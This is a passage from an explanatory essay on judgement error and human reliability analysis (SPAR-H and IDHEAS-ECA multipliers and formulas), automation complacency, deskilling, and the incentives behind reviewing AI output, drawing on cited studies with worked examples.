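Most of these studies compare groups, but a manager often wants to know why colleagues disagree about the same kind of case. The colleagues may differ in skill or strictness, or one may have been tired that day. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein show how to separate such differences by having people judge the same cases.

They use a study from around 1980 in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for 16 imaginary offenders. Some judges were harsher than others on average, which the book calls level noise. Judges also disagreed about which offenders deserved the longer sentences, and the book calls this pattern noise. The two combine as squares:

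total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each kind of variation had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, which gives a combined standard deviation of about 3.4 years. Each judge saw each case only once, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether a harsh sentence for one offender reflected that judge's lasting opinion of such crimes or just a bad morning.

To measure how much a person's judgments vary between occasions, researchers need that person to judge the same case more than once. Suppose three reviewers score the risk in one file from 0 to 100, then score it again some weeks later.

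| Reviewer | First score | Second score | Average | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 62 | 60 | 16 |
| B | 47 | 53 | 50 | 36 |
| C | 71 | 69 | 70 | 4 |

The variance between occasions is half the average squared difference, or 9.3, which is a standard deviation of about 3 points. The reviewers' averages have a variance of 100. Variation between occasions contributes half of 9.3, or about 4.7, to that figure, so the variance between people is about 95, a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. Most of the disagreement in this example comes from lasting differences between the reviewers, and more sleep would do little to reduce it.

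Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think people usually differ more from one another than from themselves on another day. Variation between occasions can still be large. They cite a study in which software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two days, and their estimates differed by 71% on average.

Some reviewers may differ only in how strict they are, not in competence. Three reviewers who agree perfectly may all be wrong. When reviewers read the same files twice, the second reading must come late enough, or the cases must be ordinary enough, that they don't recognise a file and repeat their earlier judgement.

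Performance also varies between occasions for reasons other than fatigue, such as interruptions, mood and chance. *Measuring Situational Cognitive Performance in the Wild* reports repeated smartphone tests of the same people during daily life. On one test of mental speed, people did better when they felt more energetic, but the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for practice and other circumstances. The participants were healthy and took the tests in the daytime, so they may never have been tired enough for an effect to show.

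## How do reliability engineers put numbers on the three?

Experiments have not settled how time pressure, skill and fatigue combine, but engineers who assess nuclear power plants have to assume an answer. They estimate the risk of an accident from the chances of all the failures that could lead to it, such as a pump that doesn't start or a valve that sticks. The crew can fail too, so the engineers also estimate a human error probability for every action that safety depends on, which is the chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. They call this human reliability analysis, and Xing and colleagues count about fifty methods for it.

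### From task tables to multipliers

The best-known early method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. An analyst breaks a job into steps and looks up the closest match for each in the handbook's tables. For example, the chance of operating the wrong valve is 0.001 if the right one has a clear label and stands apart from the others, and 0.01 if the labels are ambiguous.

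THERP takes a lot of training to use, and methods that rely on matching tasks work badly when a job doesn't resemble anything in the tables. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, describe how engineers simplified it into SPAR-H, which first appeared under another name in 1995 and reached its current form in 2005. (Blackman was one of its developers.)

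SPAR-H has only two types of task. Diagnosis means working out what is happening and what to do about it, and has a base error probability of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, and has a base of 0.001. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and the analyst multiplies the base probability by all eight multipliers.

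The table gives the multipliers for diagnosis for the three factors closest to availability, competence and fatigue.

| Factor | Worst rating | Poor | Normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: failure certain | Barely adequate: ×10 | ×1 | Extra: ×0.1; expansive: ×0.01 |
| Experience and training | – | Low: ×10 | ×1 | High: ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: failure certain | Degraded: ×5 | ×1 | – |

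Available time only partly matches availability, because it measures how long an operator has and not how much attention they can give. If an operator has plenty of time but six alarms to deal with at once, the analyst has to account for the alarms under stress or complexity.

### Where the multipliers come from

SPAR-H's time multipliers come from a THERP table on how likely a control-room crew is to misdiagnose an abnormal event. The error probability starts at 1 in the first minute and falls to 0.1 within 20 minutes, 0.01 within 30 minutes, 0.001 within an hour and 0.0001 within a day. SPAR-H's developers treated 30 minutes as normal, following a rule of thumb about how long operators should have before they must act, so they took the table's 0.01 as the base probability. They matched "barely adequate" time to 20 minutes, where the error probability is ten times the base, which gives the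 multiplier of 10.

In this table, a crew that loses ten of its thirty minutes becomes ten times as likely to fail. That may be reasonable for a reactor fault, but SPAR-H attaches the multiplier to the words "barely adequate" rather than to a number of minutes. An analyst who uses it for a different kind of job assumes that a shortage of time does as much harm there.

The training multiplier has weaker support. THERP deals with experience mainly through stress. In its tables, high stress multiplies errors by up to 5 for skilled operators and up to 10 for novices. In 1995 the developers of SPAR-H used that 10 as the multiplier for inexperienced, poorly trained crews. But that 10 measures how much worse novices get under stress, not how much worse they are than skilled operators. For the difference between novices and skilled operators, Boring and Blackman cite a factor of only 2 from THERP,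 and their comparison of the 2005 multipliers with THERP lists a 2 beside SPAR-H's 10. With a multiplier of 2, low training would raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.02, not to 0.1. The developers later used expert judgment to cut the multiplier for action tasks from 10 to 3, but kept it at 10 for diagnosis.

In THERP, stress raises the probability of error more for novices than for experts. SPAR-H removes this interaction by applying THERP's stress multipliers for skilled staff to everyone and treating training as a separate factor.

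Fitness for duty has the least data behind it. The developers knew that unfit operators had contributed to well-known accidents, but found little evidence for separate degrees of unfitness. In 1995 they deliberately set a cautious multiplier of 25 for use whenever fitness was in doubt. Four years later they split this into two levels. The method now assumes that an unfit operator is certain to fail. For degraded fitness, it multiplies the probability of error by 5, slightly more than in HEART, a European method from the 1980s.

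That multiplier of 5 applies to both diagnosis and action, and to any kind of fatigue. In experiments, a night without sleep impaired simple attention far more than reasoning, so one multiplier is unlikely to suit both a crew watching for an alarm and a crew working out what caused it. The word "degraded" also doesn't distinguish one bad night from two weeks of short nights.

### A worked example

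Suppose a crew has to diagnose a fault, and time, training and fitness may each be poor. The other five factors are normal.

| Poor conditions | Calculation | SPAR-H estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Barely adequate time | 0.01 × 10 | 0.10 |
| Low training | 0.01 × 10 | 0.10 |
| Degraded fitness | 0.01 × 5 | 0.05 |
| Fitness and either time or training | 0.01 × 10 × 5 | 0.50 |
| Time and training | 0.01 × 10 × 10 | 1.00 |
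| All three | 0.01 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 5, then corrected | 0.83 |

With all three conditions the product is 5, which is impossible for a probability. The 2005 handbook therefore has a correction for cases with three or more poor factors:

P = P₀M / [P₀(M − 1) + 1]

Here P₀ is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers. In the example, M is 500, so P = 5 / (0.01 × 499 + 1) = 5/5.99 ≈ 0.83.

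In the table, a crew with too little time and training is thus certain to fail, but has a 17% chance of success if it is also tired. This apparent benefit of fatigue arises because the correction applies only when at least three factors are poor, so the two results come from different rules.

The correction itself is sensible. It multiplies the odds of an error, whereas the basic method multiplies the probability, so the result can never reach 1, however large the multipliers are. For example, a probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 500 gives 500 to 99, which is a probability of 500/599, or 0.83. If analysts used this rule in every case, time and training together would give 0.50, and adding fatigue would raise that to 0.83, as it should.

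Adding a mild third factor can even lower the estimate. SPAR-H's multiplier for high (but not extreme) stress is 2. If the crew with poor time and training is stressed but not tired, M is 200 and the estimate falls from 1.00 to 0.67. Two factors can also multiply to 500 without triggering the correction. Missing procedures have a multiplier of 50, so with barely adequate time the estimate is again 5, and the analyst has to cut it to 1.

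The problem appears only when the estimate is already high. For an action task with a base error probability of 0.001, short time and low training give 0.03, and adding fatigue raises the corrected estimate to 0.13. An engineer who only wants to find dangerous situations may not mind whether the estimate is 0.83 or 1, since both mean that the crew will probably fail. But the anomaly matters to anyone choosing a remedy, because under SPAR-H, replacing the tired crew with an equally untrained but rested one would raise the estimated chance of failure.

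### Running out of time and getting it wrong

The NRC published a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, in 2020. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, explain that it separates two ways of failing. A crew may simply not finish in time, or it may have enough time and make an error. The total probability of failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt is the chance that the task takes longer than the time available. Pc is the chance of an error in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams, assuming there is enough time. The crew succeeds only if it avoids both kinds of failure, so the formula multiplies the two chances of success and subtracts the result from 1.

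To estimate Pt, the analyst gives an average and a standard deviation for both the time available and the time the task needs. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated:

Pt = 1 − Φ[(A − N) / √(sA² + sN²)]

A is the average time available, N is the average time needed, and sA and sN are their standard deviations. Suppose a crew has 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and needs 20, with a standard deviation of 4. The 10-minute difference is two combined standard deviations, so Pt is 2.3%. If Pc is 5%, the total is 7.2%. If the crew has only 25 minutes, Pt rises to 16% and the total to 20%.

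A crew that knows it is short of time may also think less carefully, and IDHEAS-ECA counts this effect in Pc. If time pressure doubled Pc to 10% in the example, the total would be 24%. SPAR-H has one multiplier for available time, so it can't distinguish a crew that would have reached the right answer five minutes too late from one that rushed to a wrong answer.

However, separating Pt from Pc doesn't isolate skill or fatigue. Unskilled or tired operators often work more slowly and less accurately, so either condition could raise both. An analyst who includes fatigue only in Pc, and bases the time needed on rested crews, will underestimate the risk.

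### Adding instead of multiplying

IDHEAS-ECA has 20 factors. Three set the base probability of an error: how good the information is, how familiar the situation is and how complex the task is. The other 17 modify that probability, and include training, mental fatigue, time pressure and multitasking. Because it includes multitasking, the method covers divided attention more directly than SPAR-H does. Competence affects the estimate through two factors, since familiarity with the situation helps set the base probability and training modifies it.

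Each modifying factor has a weight, w, which is the error rate with the poor condition divided by the error rate without it. The weights combine by addition:

P = P₀ × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] × C / Re

Re allows for the chance that the crew notices and corrects the error, and C allows for interactions between factors. Both default to 1, and Xing and colleagues advise changing C only if data justify it.

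SPAR-H's multipliers can illustrate the difference between adding and multiplying weights, although IDHEAS-ECA has its own weights and would partly count short time in Pt. If the weights are 10 for a hurried crew, 10 for an untrained one and 5 for a tired one, adding gives a combined weight of 1 + 9 + 9 + 4 = 23, while multiplying gives 500. With a base error probability of 0.01, the additive estimate for a crew with all three problems is 0.23.

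The choice of rule also changes what a manager can expect from fixing one problem. The table starts with all three conditions poor.

| What the manager fixes | SPAR-H as written | Multiplying the odds every time | Adding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Fatigue | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Training | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Time | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

If a model adds a weight for each problem, eliminating fatigue prevents four errors per 100 diagnoses, regardless of the crew's other problems. If it uses multipliers instead, eliminating fatigue prevents four errors per 100 when the crew is otherwise in good condition, but 40 per 100 when the crew is also short of time. Plant managers who accepted the multiplicative model would therefore focus on crews with several problems at once.

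Adding doesn't always keep the estimate below 1 either. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, tested this for the NRC at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. For each of the five kinds of error, they combined the three most severe weights in IDHEAS-ECA with 3,671 base probabilities. In their appendix, 2% of the results for errors in coordination between teams exceeded 1, as did 86% of those for errors in understanding, and the highest value was 48. The main text gives a lower range, from about 1% to nearly 50%. The cases were deliberately extreme, so these percentages don't show how often the problem arises in practice. They recommend converting the results with an S-shaped curve, which would keep them below 1 and in the same order.

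IDHEAS-ECA draws on a broader base of evidence than SPAR-H, including operating records, simulator results and psychology experiments. NRC staff relied most on error data that nuclear plants had collected systematically. They still had to fill gaps with interpolation and engineering judgement, so a weight from IDHEAS-ECA may not be a measured value either.

### Which rule is right?

Baweja and colleagues also reviewed older methods, most of which multiply, and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them. The interviewees generally said that they had followed the custom in the field and that there was no strong mathematical reason for multiplying. Some also liked that multiplying gives higher, more cautious estimates. Several cared little about the exact numbers and thought the methods were more useful for finding out what makes a task difficult.

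Most of the methods also assume that the factors are independent, but all but one of the interviewees believed that they affect one another. They had kept the assumption because nobody knew how to model the relationships and because a simple method is easier to use. CREAM, a 1998 method by Erik Hollnagel, is a partial exception, since the analyst adjusts some conditions to reflect others. For example, if four of five related conditions, such as available time, time of day and training, make performance worse, the analyst should treat general working conditions as making it worse too.

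Published experiments mostly support adding the effects of separate factors. In studies of paired conditions, such as heat and noise, the combined effect was usually about the sum of the separate effects and very rarely larger. In a 1999 study, Michael Mount and colleagues found no interaction between ability and conscientiousness in job performance. The developer of HEART said there was no evidence that factors together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and that they sometimes partly cancel out, as when noise offsets the effects of sleep loss. But a developer of NARA, a later version of HEART for nuclear plants, recalled data in which several factors together did more harm than addition would predict.

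This evidence has limited relevance to SPAR-H's large multipliers. If two conditions each raise errors by 20%, adding gives an increase of 40% and multiplying gives 44%, a difference few experiments could detect. If each condition raises errors tenfold, adding gives 19 times as many errors and multiplying gives 100 times. Studies of mild conditions therefore can't settle which rule applies to severe ones. Most also tested only two conditions at a time, and heat and noise may not combine the way fatigue and lack of skill do.

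The word "independent" adds to the confusion. Baweja and colleagues suggest adding the effects of independent factors, and say that multiplying may suit factors that interact. But as with tired experts and novices, whether effects interact depends on the scale. Adding assumes that they don't interact when measured as extra errors, and multiplying assumes that they don't when measured as ratios.

The label "additive" can also mislead. Baweja and colleagues describe one older method, SLIM, as the exception that adds its factors. In SLIM, experts rate each factor, and the analyst adds the weighted ratings to get an index, S. The error probability then follows from:

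log P = aS + b

where a and b are constants that the analyst sets using tasks with known error rates. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so SLIM's factors actually multiply the error probability.

Baweja and colleagues conclude that the question is still open and call for experiments on combinations of three factors. For now, addition is probably the better default when several multipliers are large, because multiplying them quickly produces impossible values. But an analyst should calculate the result both ways and be wary of any decision that depends on which rule is right.

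### When the factors overlap

Poor conditions also tend to occur together. A short-staffed plant may have crews that are both tired and rushed, and researchers who recorded only fatigue would attribute to it some of the errors that came from rushing.

Suppose the true error rate is 1% for rested crews with enough time. Rushing triples it, fatigue doubles it, and the two together multiply it by six. Suppose also that tired crews are rushed 80% of the time and rested crews only 20%. The average error rates are then:

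rested crews: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

tired crews: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%

A researcher who knew only which crews were tired would conclude that fatigue multiplies errors by 3.7, when the true figure is 2. An analyst who then multiplied this by the correct factor of 3 for rushing would get about 11 instead of 6, counting some of the harm from rushing twice. Adding the two figures would not solve the problem, because the figure for fatigue would still be inflated.

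In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth uses statistics to address the overlap between factors. Factor analysis finds groups of conditions that tend to vary together, so that an analyst can merge factors that largely measure the same thing. Groth also identifies "error contexts", combinations of factors that make errors more likely than the same factors would alone. The resulting model replaces the usual simple calculations with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities with new evidence.

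This approach allows one combination of conditions to be much worse than its parts while another is not, which neither adding nor multiplying can do. But it needs much more data. Error records can show which conditions occur together when something goes wrong. To estimate a probability, an analyst also needs to know how often crews succeeded under the same conditions, which plants have less reason to record.

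### Testing the estimates in a simulator

Plant simulators can provide data on both successes and failures. The International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews in a simulator. The NRC (2011) published the results of the study's second phase in a report prepared with the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

Simulators are poorly suited to checking small probabilities. Suppose 20 crews each face a fault once. If the chance of failure is 0.01, all 20 crews will succeed with a probability of 82%. If it is 0.05, that probability is still 36%. A perfect record would therefore not rule out a failure rate five times an estimate of 0.01. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 0.01, researchers would need about 300 runs without a failure.

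Severe conditions are easier to test, because failures should be common. If 20 hurried, poorly trained and tired crews tried the diagnosis in the worked example, SPAR-H would predict about 17 failures. Adding the multipliers instead of multiplying them would predict about 5. Even a small experiment could distinguish these predictions, but it could not show whether a wrong prediction came from the rule or from the multipliers. To find that out, researchers would also need groups with each condition alone, and ideally with each pair.

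Such an experiment would be hard to run with working crews, because plants try not to employ poorly trained or tired operators. Researchers could use trainees and keep some of them awake overnight, but would then have to assume that the results apply to licensed operators.

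## What happens when the task is to check a machine's output?

The crews in those simulators have to find and deal with faults themselves. Many operators now mostly watch a machine do the work, and act only when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement leaves people with the jobs they are worst prepared for.

Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge overstated the evidence in citing Mackworth's experiments as proof that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Detection in such experiments often falls by only 10 or 20 percentage points. Monitoring is still difficult, though. An alarm can replace the operator's monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making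 operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Taking over control of a plant requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves the plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the plant is swinging because of a fault or because of the correction. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who is monitoring the plant and has to act at once has no time to do so.

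Operators take over from automation when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation tends to leave them with less skill and a heavier workload. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge supported these claims more with examples and argument than with measurements, which came later.

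### Watching a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, while for others it switched every ten minutes between catching many and catching few.

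After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures. On average they detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% among people whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very well, however reliable the routine was, so lack of skill doesn't explain the misses. Boredom doesn't explain them either, because the people with the least to do performed best. Participants who were busy steering had apparently stopped looking at a routine that seemed predictable.

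People who check a machine's output can become complacent. They can also show a related problem called automation bias, which means following the machine's advice, or taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking the evidence. An operator who misses a fault because no alarm sounded makes an omission error, and one who acts on wrong advice makes a commission error. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and traced both largely to attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

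Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. But in a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, people who had experienced a diagnostic aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it could fail, though this did not clearly reduce the number who followed a wrong diagnosis. People sometimes look at the evidence against a machine's advice and discount it, or look without taking it in, and checking more often would not prevent either error.

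Checking a reliable machine less often is also partly sensible, because someone with three tasks should spend less time on the one that seldom needs attention. Complacency is an error only if the operator checks less than the machine's reliability warrants, and most workplaces have not worked out how much checking that is.

### Wandering minds

If trust in a machine frees people to think about something else, their minds should wander more when the machine is more reliable. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested this with 16 people who supervised a simulated drone's autopilot in two sessions of about 50 minutes. The autopilot steered the wrong way round 40% of the obstacles in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, participants reported what they had been thinking about.

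The 16 participants trusted the more reliable autopilot more (3.8 out of 5, against 2.9), but their minds wandered about equally often in both sessions. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten, so time on task had a clear effect. Reliability had no clear effect, although 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate one. The participants were also new to the system, and Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may take longer to develop.

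Experienced people also have trouble monitoring machines. In 1972 an airliner descended into the Florida Everglades while its crew was troubleshooting a burned-out indicator light. Airlines then made one of the two pilots responsible for monitoring, which includes calling out as the aircraft approaches each assigned altitude. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) watched 16 working Boeing 747 pilots do this in a simulator. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%.

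The pilots did not get worse towards the end of a flight segment, though the segments lasted only about 16 minutes. They made 82% of the callouts when they had nothing else to do, but only 42% when they were on the radio, talking to the other pilot or operating equipment. Even so, 20 of the 35 misses happened when the pilot had no other visible task. When Casner and Schooler asked pilots what they were thinking about, 36% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight.

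Whether pilots missed callouts depended on when their minds wandered. Near the airport, they had gaps between altitude assignments and mostly daydreamed during those gaps, without missing callouts. Earlier in the descent, each assignment followed directly on the last, but pilots still daydreamed, and they missed callouts. An airline that only reduced radio calls would therefore prevent some of the misses but probably not most.

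### Taking over

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied the second of the jobs that automation leaves to people. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. Half used a system that found aircraft on course to pass too close together and moved one of them to a new altitude. The other half used a system that only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and had to decide for themselves. Both systems dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the other six, which the students had to find and resolve.

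Students using the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but were not clearly less likely to resolve them. The delay fits an earlier meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as machines take on more of a job, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at taking over.

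Every three minutes, students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the system from 1 to 10. When students rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. A student who normally resolves 70% of missed conflicts would resolve about 57% after a one-point rise in workload, and about 63% after a one-point rise in fatigue.

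These effects are hard to separate because students who felt busier also tended to feel more tired, and the researchers tested each rating in its own statistical model. Some of the apparent effect of fatigue may be due to workload, and vice versa. The ratings also predict performance inconsistently. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who trusted the automation more than usual were slower to take over, but in the new experiment such students were more likely to succeed. Griffiths and colleagues also could not reproduce the earlier results on fatigue. A supervisor could not yet rely on these ratings to decide when an operator needs relief.

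### Does expertise protect against bad advice?

The students were novices, and a skilled reviewer ought to be better at recognising a machine's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2023. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suspicion rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the ratings themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

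| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the machine's suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at those cases would have seen three groups of radiologists performing about equally well. When the suggestion was wrong, experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

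Written advice from a language model can have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 23 percentage points. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the bias.

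### Losing practice

Operators also have to keep their expertise through years of working with the machine. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues report other tests of the same sixteen 747 pilots. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft that do much of the flying and navigation automatically. All had learned to fly by hand from basic instruments, but only two said they ever practised it with all the aids switched off.

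The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. During the descent towards the airport, they missed more assigned speeds and altitudes when flying by hand than when using autopilot, but the difference could be due to chance. They made few errors on the final approach, which they flew only by hand. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. This phase was busier, and some missed their assigned speeds.

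The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. None had recently practised navigating with the older radio equipment. Without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. This matches the general pattern that mental skills fade more than physical ones.

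Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. They suggest that pilots who actively follow the automation can keep these skills. But the pilots took the tests only once, so nobody knows how well each would have done before years of automated flying. Pilots who were always weaker at navigation may also pay less attention to it.

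In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

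*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss of this kind, and points out that the comparison was not randomised. The patients, the season or other trends at the centres may have differed between the two periods. When the study appeared, the computer scientist Venet Osmani raised the possibility that the doctors were simply busier, since the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

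It is also unclear what the doctors would have lost. They were still doing colonoscopies, and three months is probably too short a time to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the machine to mark something, and searched less thoroughly without it. That would be a change in how they used their attention, and a reminder might reverse it faster than retraining would.

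A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

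| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, their results were close to where they had started, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

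This doesn't rule out a loss as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds of finding a growth ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, which would allow a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not improved their results, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors gained experience over the years of the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

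AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But they studied only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Together, the colonoscopy studies make skill loss a real possibility, but nobody has yet established that it occurs.

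### Is checking AI output tiring?

Bainbridge described monitoring as among the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible". Research on the strain of reviewing AI output is recent and relies mostly on self-reports. Julie Bedard and colleagues published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. Workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those who did little. About 14% of the people who used AI at work reported what the researchers call "AI brain fry", mental exhaustion that the researchers attribute to using or overseeing too many AI tools. However, people who used AI to get rid of routine tasks reported less burnout.

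The survey is good evidence that many people find this work draining. It can't establish that the oversight caused the fatigue, since people who oversee a lot of AI may also have longer hours, more responsibility or less sleep. Workers who are already tired may also find the same amount of checking harder. Nor can the survey separate fatigue, which requires rest, from the strain of having too many outputs to check, which would ease as soon as the queue shortened.

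How exhausted people feel also doesn't show how many errors they miss. In the sleep experiments, people on short nights stopped feeling sleepier while their performance kept getting worse. Conversely, an office reviewer who feels worn out might work just as accurately by trying harder. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several hours of either checking AI output or doing the same work themselves, then give both groups the same test.

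Griffiths and colleagues' experiment has some of these features, because it assigned students to their systems at random and recorded their misses. The students felt no more tired with one system than with the other. But the experiment compared two kinds of automation and had no group working without automation, and its sessions totaled only an hour and a half.

### Why check a machine that is nearly always right?

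A rested, skilled reviewer with plenty of time may still not check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argue that better AI makes this more likely. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, reviewers of a reliable system spend nearly all their effort on output that was already correct, so an employer has to pay more and more to keep them checking. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

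*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version. Suppose the AI makes an error with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e catches it with probability q(e). Then:

chance that the final output is wrong = p × [1 − q(e)]

If pay depends only on whether the final output is correct, the cost of getting any fixed amount of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero.

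Suppose checking an item takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80% of errors, while a reviewer who doesn't check catches none. The employer pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. If p is the chance that an item contains an error, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 0.8p, so the bonus must be at least $1/(0.8p) for checking to be worth the effort. The last column is calculated for an employer who loses $10,000 per error.

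| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus per correct item | What checking saves the employer per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $800 |
| 1% | $125 | $80 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $8 |

At an error rate of 1%, a check that takes $1 of effort still saves $80, but the employer would have to pay $125 to get it. The bonus is so expensive because the employer pays it on almost every item, including all those that needed no correction. A fine of $125 for each missed error would create the same incentive for much less money, but few employees would accept it. The employer could also avoid the expensive bonus by planting errors and paying people to find them.

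Employers may respond by giving up on checking or delaying the better system. According to the Wharton summary, they may even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the outcome also depends on how good reviewers believe the AI to be. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of items and reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving 2% of items wrong. A new version makes errors in only 4%, but reviewers overestimate it and catch only 40% of them, leaving 2.4% wrong. More errors remain after review even though the AI makes fewer.

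These mathematical models assume that people care about pay and effort, but real reviewers may also care about patients, colleagues or their own reputation. The models still explain why telling people to be careful might fail even when they have the time and the skill. When errors are rare, people also become slower to report them, as the experiments on rare targets found.

### Does the older research apply to written work?

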